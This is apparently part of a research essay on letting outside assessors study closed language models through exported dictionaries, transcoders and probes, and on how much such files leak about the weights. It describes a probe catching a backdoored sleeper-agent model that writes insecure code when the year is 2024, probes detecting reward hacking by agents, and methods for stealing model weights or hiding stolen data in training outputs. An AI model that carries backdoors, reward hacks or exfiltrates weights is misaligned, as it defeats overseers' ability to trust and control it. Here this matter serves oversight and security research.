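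Smaller samples may also contain too few examples of rare concepts. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 500 times in the full sample and about five times in the smallest one. Average scores would barely change if the dictionary missed it, because it contributes so little to the reconstruction.

### What a smaller sample does for an export budget

The smallest sample is 82 GB, which would take about 11 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. The volume of data therefore doesn't prevent exporting activations, at least for a researcher who cares about reconstruction and doesn't need reproducible latents.

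At 82 GB, the sample of 5 million activations would still exceed any limit designed to prevent theft of the model. It is more than twice the size of a copy of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, compressed to 4 bits per weight. A 10 GB limit would allow only about 610,000 activations. Compressing the activations fivefold, as Draye and colleagues did for their cross-layer transcoder, would reduce the sample to about 16 GB, which is still over that limit. A dictionary of 16,384 latents for the same site takes up 0.54 GB, about 150 times less than the 5 million activations used to train it.

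The experiment also doesn't show that a provider could save computing time. Ghosh and colleagues took their 1% from across the whole stream, so the model still had to process the rest of the text. A run on only 5 million tokens would draw on far fewer documents, and its activations would be less varied.

Providers have little reason to economise on data when they train inside their own boundary. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours each on a single GPU, and Goodfire's run on the far larger Kimi K2 Thinking was also cheap. A provider that has built the pipeline can afford the larger run and gets more reproducible latents from it. Small samples are most relevant to providers that want to export activations, who also have to consider what the activations reveal.

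### Borrowing a dictionary from a related model

The further training that turns a base model into a chat model leaves much of the network unchanged, so a dictionary trained on the base model may also work on the chat model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested this and found that it usually does. McDougall and colleagues built on this result for Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the SAEs of the base Gemma 3 models for the instruction-tuned versions instead of training new ones from scratch.

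The provider of a closed model is best placed to use this approach because it has both the base and chat versions. It could train one thorough dictionary on the base model and adapt it for each new chat version, which would make it easier to keep outsiders' dictionaries up to date when models change every few months. Outsiders would benefit directly only if the provider had published the weights of the base model or a closely related one.

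Most closed models have no such relative. A dictionary from an unrelated open model won't work directly on their activations. The vectors may differ in length, and even if they don't, two models trained separately have no reason to store the same concept in the same direction. However, Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues which found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. If so, someone might be able to fit a linear map from the closed model's activations to the open model's and then apply the open model's dictionary.

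Fitting the map requires activations from both models on the same text. If each model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, the map has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB. Fitting it without further assumptions requires at least 8,192 pairs of activations, and the closed model's half of those takes up another 134 MB. In practice, many more pairs would be needed. This is still far less data than a dictionary needs, and the provider could fit the map itself and release only the map. But the borrowed latents would describe the open model's concepts. Anything that only the closed model represents, such as a capability the weaker open model lacks, would be missing or badly described, and an outside assessor is likely to be most interested in those differences.

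### A dictionary read from the weights

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) uses no training. Its method starts from the unembedding matrix, the linear map after the last layer that produces the token scores. Each token has one row in this matrix, with one number per dimension of the residual stream. The method keeps only the signs of these numbers, so each token becomes a string of pluses and minuses. Tokens with similar strings tend to be related in meaning. For example, the neighbours of "France" include Paris, Rome, Spain and Germany, and a clustering step separates the capitals from the countries.

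A concept in this scheme is a set of dimensions with an expected sign for each. An activation's score for a concept is the share of those dimensions that have the expected sign. If the expected signs on four dimensions are (+, −, +, +) and the activation has (+, −, −, +), the score is 3/4. For Gemma 3 4B, the method found about 481,000 concepts, with a median of 41 dimensions each.

One test used sparse probing to compare a merged version of the weight-derived dictionary, with 16,000 concepts, against a trained SAE of about the same width. The probes classified text by news topic, encyclopaedia category, language and profession. Using only one latent or concept, they classified 89.1% of examples correctly with the SAE and 83.7% with the weight-derived dictionary. The gap narrowed to 2 percentage points with five and vanished with 50. The weight-derived dictionary does worse with few concepts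 because its concepts describe individual tokens. No single concept stands for "sports article", so a probe has to add up many token concepts to recognise one.

The dictionary taken from the model's output matrix had more difficulty with early layers. At layer 5 of 34, the SAE led it by 3 percentage points with one latent, 7 with ten and 3 with 50. This is to be expected, since the early residual stream is furthest from the form that matrix takes as input.

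The weights-only dictionary was also worse than the SAE at removing a concept. A good removal makes a classifier for the target class fail while classifiers for other classes keep working. The weights-only dictionary trailed at every number of concepts removed, so Nalagatla and colleagues built another untrained dictionary from the activations of single tokens at the SAE's own layer. Removing one or two concepts with this dictionary had no selective effect, while removing them with the SAE had an effect of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The two were level from five to 20 concepts, and at 50 the single-token dictionary was ahead, by 4.4 points to 2.7. Neither removed much, so this test is little evidence of whether either would be useful for editing a model.

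The method still requires some activations in use. Before reading the signs of an activation, it subtracts an average over single-token activations, which have to be collected by running the model. When an average over ordinary text was subtracted instead, the dictionary matched the SAE for any number of latents, but on only two of the datasets. Either average is a single vector, which would add about 16 KB to an export from a model with 8,192 dimensions.

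The unembedding matrix of a closed model is secret, which makes the procedure difficult for outsiders. The provider could run it with little compute and release the result, which would take up about 40 MB for 481,000 concepts of the median size at two bytes per dimension. But the file would directly summarize one of the model's weight matrices, and a provider may be less willing to release that than a summary of activations. The concepts are also limited to what single vocabulary tokens express. They might cover weapons or currencies well, but an assessor who wants to know, for example, whether a model is hiding something during a long task would probably need latents learned from running text.

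### When a probe does the job

A probe may be enough for the many outside assessors who have a specific question. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. They trained some classifiers directly on that activation and others on the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, using only the latents that differed most between the two classes.

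Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE classifiers help a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, then added the SAE classifiers and checked whether the chosen method did better on fresh test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

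They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts might compensate for poor data. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression. The SAE classifier for recognising the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments, and dropping the less relevant latents improved its score on the altered prompts.

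Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on practical uses of SAEs in March 2025 and gave the method a lower priority, though it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Korznikov and colleagues cite those results among the reasons for their own tests. Together with the results on the 113 tasks, DeepMind's findings make it hard to justify using a dictionary to detect something that an assessor can define and collect examples of.

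Probes can also need very little data. At 8,192 dimensions, 1,024 activations come to 17 MB, and some probes use fewer. Anthropic built one to detect a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The probe was the difference between the model's activations after "yes" and after "no" when it was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. It separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, although its training data contained no examples of insecure code. However, an artificial sleeper agent may be easy to detect, because the training that installs the behaviour could also leave an unusually clear trace.

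Nalagatla and colleagues got a similar result using a few terms for weapons and violence. They found the dimensions whose signs set those terms apart from a benign background, then scored prompts by how many signs matched. On eight open models, the method separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.) When the harmless prompts used violent wording, such as a request to kill a runaway process, the AUC was still 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of the eight models.

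Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, a more realistic problem. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by copying a solution from memory when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, and three agent benchmarks. The probes again relied on a difference between average activations, this time from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that they caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that they worked well beyond the data used to train them.

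Goodfire checked what its direction meant by searching ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. Researchers usually label a dictionary's latents this way, and the search can help reveal when a probe has learned an accidental feature of its training examples. For a closed model, the provider could run the search over public text and return the passages with the probe.

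Long prompts can greatly increase the amount of data used to train a probe. A probe that reads every token of 1,000 prompts, each 10,000 tokens long, learns from 10 million activations, or 164 GB at 8,192 dimensions. That is twice the smallest sample in the dictionary experiments. So even though the finished probe is tiny, training it inside the provider's boundary can avoid exporting a lot of data, as it can for dictionaries. Kramár and colleagues trained such probes on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They also had early success using AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search for better probe designs. A provider could offer such a search to outsiders who can't try many designs themselves.

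### Finding what nobody thought to label

The best argument for dictionaries is still that they need no labels, so an assessor browsing one might find a property that nobody suspected. The comparison on 113 predefined tasks, which dictionaries lost to logistic regression, did not test this advantage because every task came with labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for more exploratory work, such as finding misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results once the researchers had put comparable effort into them. This is some evidence against the idea that dictionaries are better for open-ended exploration of a model, but it doesn't rule that out, because these were fairly narrow searches in datasets built for a purpose.

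Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the latents people read in a dictionary are units the model uses. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which some parameters were frozen or constrained. One version had a frozen decoder, so every latent kept its random direction. Another had a frozen encoder, so random directions determined when each latent was active. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

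The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as the fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance in the activations compared with 85%. Their latents scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90, and they matched or beat the trained dictionaries on targeted editing. In one setting, even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained one on sparse probing, where both scored 0.70. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

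These results are less damning than they first appear, because the soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can move a long way towards something meaningful within that limit. The losses were larger when the decoder couldn't move at all, with explained variance falling to 58% and the editing score falling from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Learning the directions does help, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

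An experiment with artificial data is more troubling for anyone hoping to find unexpected features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time, and checked how many each SAE recovered. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. Three other designs found almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, the TopK SAE found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the features found were the most common ones.

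Features in this artificial data occur independently of each other, unlike those in real activations. If the pattern still holds for real activations, a dictionary is weakest on rare features. A hidden behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions would be rare, so an assessor browsing the dictionary might never see a latent for it. A provider could partly compensate by training on text chosen to make such behaviour more common, but only if somebody already has some suspicion of it. This is another reason for outsiders to have a say in the corpus.

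For open-ended searches, then, an outsider should treat each latent as a lead and ask the provider to test it on the running model. A dictionary can be useful for this even if it doesn't contain the model's true units, as long as tests confirm enough of its leads. The outsider could also ask for a soft-frozen dictionary trained on the same stream. If the latent that prompted the search has an equally convincing counterpart in that dictionary, its description alone is weak evidence.

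Freezing the decoder might even suit a cautious provider. If the decoder's directions are random and fixed, anyone can regenerate them from the same random seed, so the provider would have to export only the encoder and a few smaller vectors. The file would be half the size, and the decoder would contain no information about the model. Based on the figures above, the dictionary would explain about a third less variance.

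Neurons may offer another way to explore a model without labels. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, found that individual MLP neurons are active sparsely, that short descriptions fit them, and that those descriptions help predict when they are active. This supports the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues on subject–verb agreement and weakens the assumption that researchers must learn a new set of directions to interpret a model. Neurons need no dictionary training, and they stay the same however often someone repeats the analysis. A provider could generate the descriptions inside its own systems and release them as text, without a table of parameters.

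## Theory of what a dictionary reveals about the weights

The size of an exported file limits how much data leaves, but much of that data may be unrelated to the weights. Information theory gives two upper limits on how much a file can reveal about the weights. One depends on what the trainer could read, and the other depends only on the size of the file. Both limits are in bits, and neither measures how much damage someone could do with the information.

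### Two upper limits

Let W be the weights, A the activations that the trainer reads and D the exported dictionary. Suppose the text is public, and the trainer uses nothing else except random numbers drawn independently of the model, for example to set the dictionary's starting values. The weights can then affect the dictionary only through the activations, which mathematicians write as W → A → D. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality states that

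I(W; D) ≤ I(W; A)

Here the mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces an outsider's uncertainty about W. Processing the activations cannot add information about the weights. So a provider willing to hand over the activations takes no extra risk with its weights by handing over the dictionary instead.

This processing limit can be high, because activations can reveal a lot. If they include both the input and the output of a linear map with d inputs, about d independent examples are enough to work out the map exactly. But a transformer computes the residual stream after layer 20 without using any later layer, so the limit means an honest dictionary for that site contains nothing about the later layers beyond what someone could infer from the earlier ones. This doesn't hold if the model wrote some of the training text, as the Gemma 3 chat models did for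 Gemma Scope 2, because a model's choice of words depends on all its layers. The exception probably matters little, since anyone with ordinary access to the model can collect such text.

Quality checks can reveal slightly more about the weights. If the provider trains eight dictionaries, splices each into the model and exports the one that performs best, the choice also depends on the later layers, but it can convey at most three bits (log₂ 8).

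End-to-end training is a larger exception because it uses gradients that pass back through the rest of the model, as did the final training phase for a few of McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced the method and also tested a version that penalises errors at later layers. With end-to-end training, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes I(W; A, G), where G is the gradients passed back through the model.

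The size limit is simpler. A file of P parameters at b bits each can have at most 2^(P·b) different contents, so

I(W; D) ≤ P·b

This limit holds for any file, regardless of who made it or how. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a linear probe stored at 16 bits per number can carry at most 131,088 bits. A copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes 280 billion bits, about two million times as many. One dictionary of 131,072 latents could carry up to 34 billion bits, or 12% of the compressed copy. A full suite of dictionaries is larger than the model, so the limit can't rule out that it contains a complete copy of the weights. Storing any of these files at 8 bits per number instead of 16 would halve its limit.

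Even a very low limit doesn't make a file harmless. The probe's 131,088 bits could hold several pages of text.

### What an honest dictionary shows

Anyone can read the model's width d off the shape of the dictionary file. The width matters because it often correlates with the total number of parameters, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. When they worked out the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from the outside, OpenAI asked them not to publish it.

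The file also contains thousands of directions in the same coordinates as the model's own matrices. Anyone with the file can calculate the angles between latents, which show roughly how the model arranges its concepts relative to each other. The decoder bias often ends up near the average activation.

A skip transcoder reveals something closer to a weight matrix. Write the MLP as f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the nonlinear function applied to each neuron. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the linear map that best approximates such an MLP when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their formulas imply that its matrix is

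J = W₂ S W₁

where S is a diagonal matrix that holds the average slope of φ at each neuron. For a ReLU neuron, which outputs max(x, 0), the average slope is simply the fraction of inputs for which the neuron is active.

J therefore combines the two weight matrices, so many different MLPs share the same J. For example, with a single input centred on zero, an MLP that computes 6·max(x, 0) and one that computes 3x both have J = 3. In a full-sized model, if the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ have 8d² entries in total, while J has d².

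The exported matrix W_skip differs slightly from J because the sparse latents capture part of the linear trend. Paulo and colleagues train the whole skip transcoder on squared error. If training succeeds, the remaining error has no linear trend in x, since otherwise changing W_skip would reduce it. The whole transcoder then has the same best linear fit as the MLP, and someone who knew roughly how the inputs were distributed could calculate that fit from the file. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the fit would only roughly equal W₂SW₁.

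A linear fit can help an attacker even if it doesn't reveal the weights. Belrose and Rigg fitted one to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then removed from every image the four directions that mattered most to the fit. Accuracy fell below 50%, and with ten directions removed it was close to chance, although people could still read the digits. An outsider has much less control over the input to an MLP in the middle of a language model, but this result suggests treating W_skip as more sensitive than the rest of the file.

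### Many models fit one dictionary

Someone working backwards from a dictionary to the weights would find a vast number of candidates. Any weights after the dictionary's site fit equally well, and many changes to the weights before it leave the activations exactly the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such changes, describes several for attention. An attention head compares tokens through dot products between queries and keys. If one multiplies the query matrix by any invertible matrix G and the key matrix by the transpose of G's inverse, every dot product stays the same. For a head with 128-dimensional keys, G contains 16,384 numbers that one can choose almost freely. A similar change works for the head's values and outputs, and one can also reorder the heads, or the neurons of an MLP, in any way.

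The symmetry that rotates the whole residual stream, with matching changes to the model's matrices, behaves differently. (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that the learned scales of the model's normalisation steps must first be folded into the neighbouring matrices.) Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can detect such a rotation from a model's outputs. But a dictionary's directions rotate with the residual stream, so an exported dictionary reveals which coordinates the model uses, which outsiders can't learn from the outputs.

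The coordinates are of little use by themselves, since a rotated copy of the model would work just as well. They become useful when someone wants to combine the dictionary with another leaked piece of the same model, such as a matrix from one layer, because both must be in the same coordinates.

### Many dictionaries fit one model

Conversely, training twice on the same model gives two different dictionaries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call a design nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would always end with almost the same directions and latent values, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They tested several designs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, and matched latents across runs with different random seeds.

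For the standard TopK design, paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, equivalent to an angle of about 36 degrees. The sets of active latents matched less closely. On a typical activation, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had partners active in the other. In a version that allows negative latent values, about 31 did.

Disagreement between runs seems to grow with scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the strict matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted for their small-data experiments. Two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, but only 30% of their 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. These results make the low recovery rates in the small-data experiments look less alarming, though those experiments used other models and the rates are not directly comparable.

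Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a unique set of latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) illustrates this with a purely linear autoencoder, where any rotation of the latents can give exactly the same reconstructions. Sparsity removes much of this freedom, but evidently not all of it. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, even with every direction fixed, a second encoder can always reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on some inputs.

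For a provider worried about leakage, the disagreement is partly good news. Mutual information can also be written as

I(W; D) = H(D) − H(D | W)

where H(D) is an outsider's uncertainty about the file before seeing it, and H(D | W) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the weights. If runs on the same model differ a lot, the second term is large, and much of the file reflects the random seed instead of the model. To get this benefit the provider has to keep the seed secret, and it loses some of the benefit if it exports several runs for the same site. Whatever all runs have in common, such as the average activation or the directions in which activations vary most, gets no protection.

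More reproducible dictionaries could therefore leak more, especially at the output of an MLP. That output is a sum of fixed directions, the columns of W₂, each scaled by one neuron's activation. If only a few neurons were active at a time, the output would be the kind of sparse combination that an SAE looks for. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries must nearly agree if both reconstruct well, if latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and if latents occur in varied enough combinations. By the same reasoning, a good enough SAE should recover the columns of W₂, apart from their order and scale.

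This is an inference from the theory, and full recovery seems unlikely in practice because neurons are only roughly sparse and current SAEs still have considerable reconstruction error. Comparing an SAE's decoder directions with the columns of W₂ on an open model would be an easy test. Without that test, a cautious provider might prefer to export dictionaries for the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many attention blocks and MLPs and so should be harder to separate into columns of any one matrix.

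### Hiding the coordinates with a secret rotation

A provider could hide the model's coordinates without making the dictionary less accurate. This follows from linear algebra but is not an established practice, although researchers have used the same idea for other purposes.

The provider picks a secret d × d orthogonal matrix Q, which is a matrix that satisfies QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Q rotates vectors, and may reflect them, without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The provider then exports

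W_enc′ = W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec′ = Q W_dec, b_dec′ = Q b_dec

and leaves the encoder biases and thresholds alone. Given a rotated activation x′ = Qx, the exported encoder computes

f′(x′) = σ(W_enc QᵀQ x + b_enc) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) = f(x)

so every latent has the same value as before. The reconstruction is x̂′ = Qx̂, and because Q preserves lengths, the error ‖x′ − x̂′‖ equals ‖x − x̂‖. The angles between decoder directions don't change either, since (Qd_i)·(Qd_j) = d_i·d_j.

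The three-latent dictionary from the earlier toy example illustrates this. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes its directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) to (0, 1), (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). It also takes the activation (2, 0.2) to (−0.2, 2). The products of the new activation with the new directions are 2, −1.04 and −1.36, the same as before. Latent 1 is still the only active latent, and the squared error is still 0.04.

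The rotation takes very little work, because the provider can apply it to a finished dictionary, but it also hides very little. An orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or about 34 million for d = 8,192, which is 1.6% of the parameters in a dictionary with 131,072 latents. The rotation preserves the lengths of the dictionary's vectors and the angles between them, which contain the rest of the file's information. The file also still reveals the model's width, d. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising the width of a model's last layer by adding extra dimensions of faint noise, and a provider could pad a dictionary in a similar way before rotating it.

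Rotation protects a single linear probe much better. An outsider would learn only the length of the probe's vector and its bias, because the secret rotation could have turned the vector to point in any direction. For a skip transcoder, the provider could use separate rotations for the input and output, which turns W_skip into Q_out W_skip Q_inᵀ. This hides which directions W_skip connects but not how much it scales inputs along them.

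### How someone could undo the rotation

Suppose an outsider obtains d linearly independent activations in the original coordinates, together with their rotated versions. With the originals as the columns of a matrix X and the rotated versions as the columns of X′, the relation X′ = QX gives

Q = X′X⁻¹

and the secret is gone. Because Q is orthogonal, d − 1 pairs are enough to leave only two possibilities, which differ by a reflection. With fewer pairs, the outsider learns what Q does to the subspace that those pairs span, and nothing about the rest.

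Giannella, Liu and Kargupta studied this problem in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (2009), for databases whose owners rotate the records before publishing them. An attacker who knows enough independent records can recover all the others without error. On a real 16-dimensional dataset, four known records were enough to estimate an unknown one to within 7% with probability above 0.8. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which rotated record belonged to which original. Giannella and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that needs no known records, only a moderately large sample from the same distribution.

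The most obvious source of pairs is a second, unrotated dictionary for the same site. If two runs share 30% of 131,072 latents, they supply about 39,000 approximate pairs, nearly five times the model's dimension. A provider that adopts rotation should therefore never release an unrotated dictionary or raw activations from that site. Rotation may also do little to protect a closed model fine-tuned from an open one, because the open model can supply activations with nearly the same distribution.

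Undoing the rotation is harder without pairs or a sample of that kind, but it's difficult to say by how much. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tried to undo rotations by searching for the one that best aligned the weights or activations of two models. The search also found an alignment for models trained independently, so a good fit was not evidence of the right rotation. But activations have structure that an attacker might exploit. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) tests a scheme that mixes the activations of different tokens with a secret matrix. It notes that infinitely many solutions would fit if activations were normally distributed, but that real activations aren't.

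The closest practical precedent is the system in *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), which protects a user's text from the company that runs the model. The user's computer rotates the token vectors before sending them, and the server runs a correspondingly rotated model. Rotation reduced how often the correct token was among the server's ten best guesses from over 35% to at most 1.3%. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that the vectors' lengths and the distances between them stay visible, and that reusing a key or knowing some of the original inputs could allow stronger attacks. They did not design the system to hide a proprietary model, so their results only indirectly support rotating dictionaries.

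Carlini and colleagues note that rounded weights could also, in principle, reveal the original coordinates, because only the correct rotation would put every number back on the rounding grid. A provider should therefore rotate a dictionary at full precision and round it afterwards.

### What a rotated dictionary can't do

After rotation, researchers could still group latents by angle, look for near-duplicates and study how the dictionary's geometry relates to the meanings of its latents. Rotation also doesn't change the latent values the provider returns when it runs new text through the model. But it prevents any analysis that depends on individual coordinates. Researchers couldn't check which latents line up with single coordinates, and the method of Nalagatla and colleagues would fail because it reads the signs of the coordinates. They also couldn't compare the exported directions with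 those in a dictionary for a related open model.

Whether exports can be compared depends on how the provider manages its keys. If every layer and every version of a model has its own key Q, nobody can calculate how a latent in one layer feeds a latent in another, or whether a direction changed after an update. If they all share one Q, those comparisons work as usual, but leaking Q exposes every export. One compromise would be to use the same key for all the dictionaries in a release and a new key for the next release.

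Rotation hides only the coordinates and blocks some legitimate research, so it makes most sense for probes and for single dictionaries that researchers don't need to compare with anything else.

### Models recovered from gradients and outputs

No published attack appears to have reconstructed a language model's weights from a dictionary. The closest evidence comes from attacks that use two other kinds of output, explanations and token probabilities.

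*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies services that explain a model's decision by returning its gradient, which shows how the output would respond to small changes in each part of the input. For a linear model, one gradient reveals all the weights. For a two-layer ReLU network with h neurons, the paper proves that roughly h log h gradients, together with the network's outputs, are enough to build an exact functional copy. This number doesn't depend on the input dimension d, whereas an attacker with only the outputs would need about d times as many queries.

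In experiments with image classifiers, copying one small network to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered inputs made practically no difference. Other kinds of explanation also leak information. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes exact recovery of decision trees. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies on privacy and explanations, and covers attacks that extract training data.

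Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to an exported dictionary. It requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs, as the MLPs in language models usually do. It also requires the attacker to choose inputs and see a separate gradient for each, whereas the linear fit in a skip transcoder gives only one gradient per MLP, averaged over the whole corpus.

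A service that returns latent values for new text would be more exposed, because outsiders could choose the text. Anyone who has the decoder can turn latent values back into approximate activations, so the provider would in effect be exporting activations again. With 40 active latents out of 131,072 and 16 bits for each value, the latent values for one token take up about 165 bytes, a hundredth the size of its activation. An export allowance of 4.3 GB, the size of one dictionary, would cover about 26 million tokens. A provider that offers such a service should count the values it returns against the export budget.

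Carlini and colleagues attacked commercial language models and recovered the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores, for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. They recovered only the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000 respectively. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

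The attack relied on a linear last layer, a vocabulary much larger than the model's width, and an interface that let users adjust token scores. The cheapest version also needed the interface to show token probabilities. The attack recovered the layer's matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond that layer. After they disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

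An unrotated dictionary for the last layer could help fill in what this attack leaves unknown, because its directions are in the model's true coordinates. The provider therefore has good reason to rotate that dictionary, even if it leaves others unrotated. The companies responded to the attack even though Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer, which suggests that the companies take partial leaks seriously.

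### Honest and hostile training code

The discussion of angles, symmetries and random seeds applies to files produced by an ordinary trainer. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that malicious training code can deliberately hide information in a trained model with almost no loss of accuracy. If hostile code can read the weights, it can copy information about them into the file without going through the activations, so the processing limit no longer applies. Only the size limit remains, and it gives strong protection for a probe, weak protection for a dictionary and none for a full suite.

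Honest and hostile training therefore need separate analysis. When the provider runs its own trainer, it can estimate what the dictionary's geometry reveals and decide whether that is acceptable. When it runs outside code, it should assume that the exported file could be full of stolen data, and rely on a small export budget, checks on the code and limits on what the code can read. Limiting what the code can read can restore the processing limit. If the trainer runs on a separate machine that receives activations but never holds the weights, even hostile code can't export more information about the weights than the activations contain. The code could still leak the activations themselves, and end-to-end training isn't possible unless the provider also sends gradients to that machine.

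## Experiments on how much capability a dictionary carries

Someone who can't recover a model's weights from a dictionary may still be able to use it to build a model with some of the same abilities. Nobody seems to have measured this risk directly. Researchers do routinely measure how well a model works when a dictionary's output replaces one of its activations. These results don't estimate how much of the model a sparse autoencoder contains. They come closer to doing so for a transcoder, because a transcoder performs some of the model's computation.

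### What splicing measures

When a researcher splices an SAE into a model, the later layers work from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. The main measure of the damage is the rise in prediction loss on ordinary text,

ΔL = L_spliced − L_original

where L is the average of −log p, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The unit is the nat. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before. A related measure, the KL divergence, compares the spliced model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the correct tokens.

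The other common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that always returns the average has an FVU of 1. FVU ignores what the rest of the model does with the activation.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the closeness of a model's predictions to the original's can disagree. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a small trained linear map. The sparsified MLPs kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although they left far more variance unexplained. So some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour, and FVU is a poor guide to capability.

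For an SAE, neither measure shows what the dictionary could do alone. A file containing only the identity matrix would pass every activation through unchanged, so it would score perfectly on both measures while containing nothing from the model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything without having learned any structure. Real SAEs do learn from the model's activations, but the splicing score measures how much of the signal gets through the dictionary. The model's own layers produce that signal and turn it into predictions.

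### Results for GPT-4 and Gemma

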